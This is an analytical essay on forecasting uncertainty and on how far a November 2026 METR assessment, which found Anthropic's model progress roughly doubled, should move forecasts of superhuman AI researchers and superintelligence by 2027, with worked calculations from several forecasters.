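A probability doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance of a takeoff in under a year, and a forthcoming study of whether AI researchers can make up for scarce chips is equally likely to favour a fast or a slow takeoff. One forecaster has seen many similar studies and would move to 32% or 28%, while the other has seen almost none and would move to 50% or 10%. Both obey conservation of expected evidence, but on average the study would remove about 17% of the second forecaster's uncertainty and only 0.2% of the first's.

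The difference matters to anyone who can wait for more evidence before deciding. Suppose a government should take an expensive precaution only if the probability is above 40%. It wouldn't act now on either forecast. If it trusts the forecaster who would hardly update on the study, it has no reason to wait for the study, because neither result would change its decision. If it trusts the other forecaster, the study has an even chance of justifying the precaution, so the government should prepare to act quickly and might pay to have the study finished sooner.

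Forecasters can convey this by giving a range, such as "10% to 50%", instead of a single number. People often take precision as a sign of expertise, so "31%" can sound carefully measured when it is only a guess. Hájek and Strasser objected to the 7.3% in Davidson's draft partly for this reason. A range can also describe how someone would bet. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a person who would bet on an event at odds implying a 1% chance and against it at odds implying 10%, but would refuse both sides in between. Refusing can be sensible, because anyone eager to take the other side may know something the person doesn't.

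Readers can't tell what a forecast of "10% to 50%" means without an explanation. It could be the spread of several models, the range of views the forecaster might hold after another week of work, or a refusal to choose a number. A range is also hard to score, and a forecaster can claim success whatever happens. A government that would act at 40% can't use the range to decide what to do today. Rounding 37% to "fairly unlikely" also loses information, and readers will interpret the phrase in different ways.

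Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by giving one number and naming the evidence that would change it. For example, a forecaster might say "30%, but the upcoming chip study could move me to 10% or 50%." A government can act on the 30% now, and once the study is published, anyone can check whether the forecaster updated as promised. Some readers will still remember only the 30%, so when new evidence could easily change a forecast by a lot, the headline should also give the range.

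## How far one report should move a forecast

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within three weeks, forecasters who had read it disagreed about whether superintelligence was likely by the end of 2027. Several showed their calculations, so readers can see which assumptions divide them.

### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

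METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The main published measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Analysis | AECI growth since October 2025, relative to earlier growth |
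|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

A speedup of 1.9× would mean that Anthropic made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year, while 1.1× would mean that it barely sped up. The lowest alternative estimate falls outside the 95% interval, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include.

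METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case their scores are a poor guide to its progress.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks they also rule out the argument, possible when looking only at released models, that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

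METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

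Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure and the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders have to treat these conclusions as expert testimony. Suppose METR would name AI as the main cause 80% of the time when it was and 20% when it wasn't. METR naming AI would then give a reader a likelihood ratio of 4, however strong the hidden evidence is.

There are some reasons to question METR's independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic had also offered a job to one member of the team, who declined. METR acknowledged that it might lose access if it criticised redactions. It isn't clear that any of this would bias the estimate in a particular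 direction.

Some of the result was already public. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment.

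Readers who had believed Anthropic therefore had less to learn. Mowshowitz made only minor updates. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### The AI Futures Project's response

Five days after the assessment came out, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's two headline numbers imply a similar figure. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, its contribution is a factor of 1.8 if the causes add, or 2^0.8 (about 1.74) if they multiply.

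Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who made the group's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. The group then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Date for a SAR | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration |
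| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Accurate self-reports |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | How much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Davidson's simple takeoff model | Some time in 2027 | A software-only intelligence explosion |
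| AI Futures Project's model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | The model's existing assumptions |

The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they all describe recent progress at a few companies, and two of them can use the same staff reports. The date from Davidson's model also assumes a software-only intelligence explosion, which is disputed.

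The February date comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. In the median simulation that matched the speed-up, AI's research taste in September 2026 was already as good as a median human researcher's. Other evidence makes that level of taste doubtful. For the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations and choosing experiments are different tasks, but both require judgment about what is worth finding out.

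If most of the speed-up came from faster coding instead, AI could be further from a SAR than these simulations imply. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for why their model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion. They also tried requiring runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. That made the forecast later, because runs that fit both figures have slower growth than most runs that fit only the second.

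Uncertainty in the measurement should make the update smaller too. Suppose a forecaster's old model had a median speed-up of 1.3 and gave a 4% chance of more than 1.7. Treat METR's 1.3 to 3 as a 90% range, and assume the estimate of 1.7 is uncertain by the same proportion. If both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the best combined estimate is an average of the logarithms, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

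0.73 × ln 1.3 + 0.27 × ln 1.7 = ln 1.4

The forecaster should therefore estimate a speed-up of about 1.4, or about 1.5 if the old model's range should have been twice as wide. A forecaster who estimates close to 1.7 must distrust the old model almost completely, and then has little reason to use its simulations to predict what happens next.

Lifland and colleagues all now expect a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's probabilities that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

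### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version. She worked backwards from the assessment's result to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's staff.

Models improve through larger training runs and better software. Suppose software normally accounts for a share s of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If overall progress doubles, software must improve m times as fast as before, where

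(1 − s) + sm = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

The value of m is 2.5 if the share is two thirds and 3 if it is one half. Cotra's own estimate was 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, so research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. On that assumption, labour must become four to nine times as productive to double or triple software progress with the same computing power.

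Maintaining the faster pace takes even more uplift, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the uplift needed by October was around 10, meaning researchers would work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way.

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 12 in October, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her figure. She argued that if the speed-up is self-reinforcing, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the 12 came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In a separate survey of AI tool use, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

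Tadepalli thinks such a large uplift is implausible and tested it by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. The following formula reproduces the results:

research effort = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, it multiplies research effort by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Cutting experimental compute by 91% would cancel this gain, since 0.09^0.45 is about 1/2.9. Anthropic should therefore be willing to accept that cut rather than lose its best AI models. If a team's output grows with the square root of its size, Anthropic should also be willing to lose 98% of its researchers instead, because √0.02 is about 1/7. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

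OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. According to its survey, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3:

(1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) = 1.34 and 1/√0.6 = 1.29

An uplift of that size would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

The survey probably understates how much AI helps. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out the help they were already getting from GPT-5.2. AI may also help Anthropic's researchers more than OpenAI's. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is above 1.3, but far below 7.

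The question about losing 91% of computing power also has a weakness, because its formula assumes that faster researchers can make up for almost any shortage of chips. If they can't, because some ideas need large experiments, even people with a sevenfold uplift would refuse the trade, and we would learn more from their refusal about the need for large experiments than about AI's value.

### Experiments as a rival explanation

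METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's help stayed constant.

The formula gives the same result if software accounts for two thirds of progress:

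1/3 + 2/3 × 2^0.45 = 1.24

With these assumptions, it is possible to calculate the labour uplift needed to explain a given speed-up.

| Experimental compute | Labour uplift needed for a twofold speed-up | Labour uplift needed for a 1.4-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Twice the trend | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Four times the trend | 1.7 | None |

These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so the true requirements are somewhat higher. The gap between Cotra and Tadepalli still depends heavily on two quantities that neither could observe. A twofold speed-up with experimental compute on trend requires staff to be more than five times as productive. If the right figure is instead the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, and experimental compute was twice its trend, the modest uplift from OpenAI's survey would be about enough.

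METR listed training compute by research area among the data it saw, so it may have been able to check part of this explanation, but outsiders can't. The attribution also depends partly on definitions, because any extra experiments Anthropic ran only because AI had made its researchers faster are an indirect effect of AI.

The distinction still matters for forecasts. A company can't keep moving chips from other work to experiments for long. If experiments explain much of the acceleration, the pace should fall back once Anthropic has moved all the chips it can spare. If AI labour explains it, each better model should speed up the next one.

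### Earlier automation and an intelligence explosion

Davidson updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He worked out the second update by looking at each link in the feedback loop.

| Link | How Davidson's estimate changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A higher ECI score gives more research labour | Much stronger | About two years' worth of ECI progress brought far more extra labour than he expected |
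| More labour gives more research effort | Slightly stronger | Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute |
| More research effort raises ECI | A bit stronger | Some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress becoming easier |

The acceleration matters even if AI didn't cause it. If progress sped up without much extra labour, and nothing else, such as hiring or experimental compute, grew faster, then each unit of research effort must have achieved more, which strengthens the last link. Tadepalli's explanation relies on such a factor, so it weakens the evidence for both a strong feedback loop and early automation.

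Davidson became more cautious about the middle link after thinking about it further. On 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubling ruled out the strong views some economists hold about computing bottlenecks. In the 18 November version, the doubling only counts against the most extreme of these views, that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. Scarce chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs.

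The earlier estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which put the loop at about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself, gives a sense of how close the question is. Suppose that METR's findings make the three links 50%, 5% and 10% stronger. These percentages are invented to match Davidson's descriptions. The new strength would be

0.6 × 1.5 × 1.05 × 1.1 = 1.04

which is just enough for progress to accelerate without additional people or chips. If the first link became 30% stronger instead of 50%, the result would be 0.90, and the loop would fade. Davidson thinks the outcome could go either way and is less confident of an intelligence explosion than Lifland and colleagues. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress much faster.

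Neither of Davidson's updates shows that a SAR would quickly become a TED-AI. Tadepalli considers that question the main disagreement between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't. The second group often accepts that AI will automate AI research, but expects the AI to need data from other fields that faster AI research can't supply. METR studied well-specified tasks inside an AI company, so its assessment gives them no reason to change their minds.

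Kinniment and colleagues' November update gives them some support. AI was still improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that require judgment. It was also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more about its internal use of AI than Anthropic has. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target is later than the SAR dates of Lifland and colleagues, even though OpenAI's system would work under human supervision. OpenAI also expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of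 code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), showed uneven results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

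Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the standard charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The charts' time horizons, estimated from the same models' ECI scores, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure at 80% reliability and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. By this comparison, AI was 80% reliable only on tasks that take people up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

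A constant gap would delay forecast milestones by a fixed time without changing the rate of progress. If time horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or 20 months, and a 133-fold gap equals about seven, or 28 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied, so the delay could keep growing.

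The 80% standard may also make AI look worse than it is. Real work includes requests that nobody could complete, for example because some information is missing. If 15% of tasks are impossible, AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at all. Naam responds in the post to this objection and to another, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. The comparison uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

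Tadepalli also treats Google's return to the front on public benchmarks as evidence that AI's help isn't yet critical to progress at the leading companies. Google's own figures on automating research are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic.

Google catching up with its rivals should probably reduce the update a little. Suppose a forecaster gave Google a 30% chance of catching up if AI was greatly speeding up its rivals' research, and a 50% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6, which would reduce a ratio of 6 from METR's assessment to 3.6.

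### Which disagreements matter most

An invented example can show how much each disagreement affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AI is already causing a large speed-up at Anthropic. METR's findings have a 60% chance of appearing if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 6 and the probability rises to 60%. The forecaster also assumes:

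- a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 if the speed-up is large, and a 10% chance if it isn't
- a 50% chance that a SAR arriving by then would lead to a TED-AI before the year ends

The probability of a SAR by the end of 2027 is then

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%

and the probability of a TED-AI is half of that, or 20%. Before METR's assessment, the same assumptions gave 20% and 10%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

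| Assumption | Low and high values | SAR by end of 2027 | TED-AI by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of a large speed-up | 5% and 50% | 22% and 53% | 11% and 26% |
| Likelihood ratio of METR's findings | 2 and 20 | 27% and 52% | 13% and 26% |
| Chance that a large speed-up leads to a SAR in time | 30% and 80% | 22% and 52% | 11% and 26% |
| Chance that a SAR leads to a TED-AI in time | 10% and 80% | 40% and 40% | 4% and 32% |

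For a SAR, the starting probability matters about as much as anything forecasters argued about in November. For a TED-AI, the last step matters most. Both the ranges and the central values are invented, and narrowing the range for any assumption would make that assumption look less important.

Two forecasters who start from the same 20% probability can disagree as much as real forecasters do if they differ on the other three assumptions. One who uses the high values goes from 24% to 68% for a SAR, with 55% for a TED-AI, inside the range that Lifland and colleagues gave. One who uses the low values goes from 14% to 17% for a SAR, with 2% for a TED-AI.

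If Anthropic published everything it had redacted and the two forecasters agreed on a likelihood ratio of 6, their probabilities for a TED-AI would still be 42% and 2%. If they kept their different readings of METR's assessment but agreed on a 50% chance of getting from SAR to TED-AI, the probabilities would be 34% and 8%.
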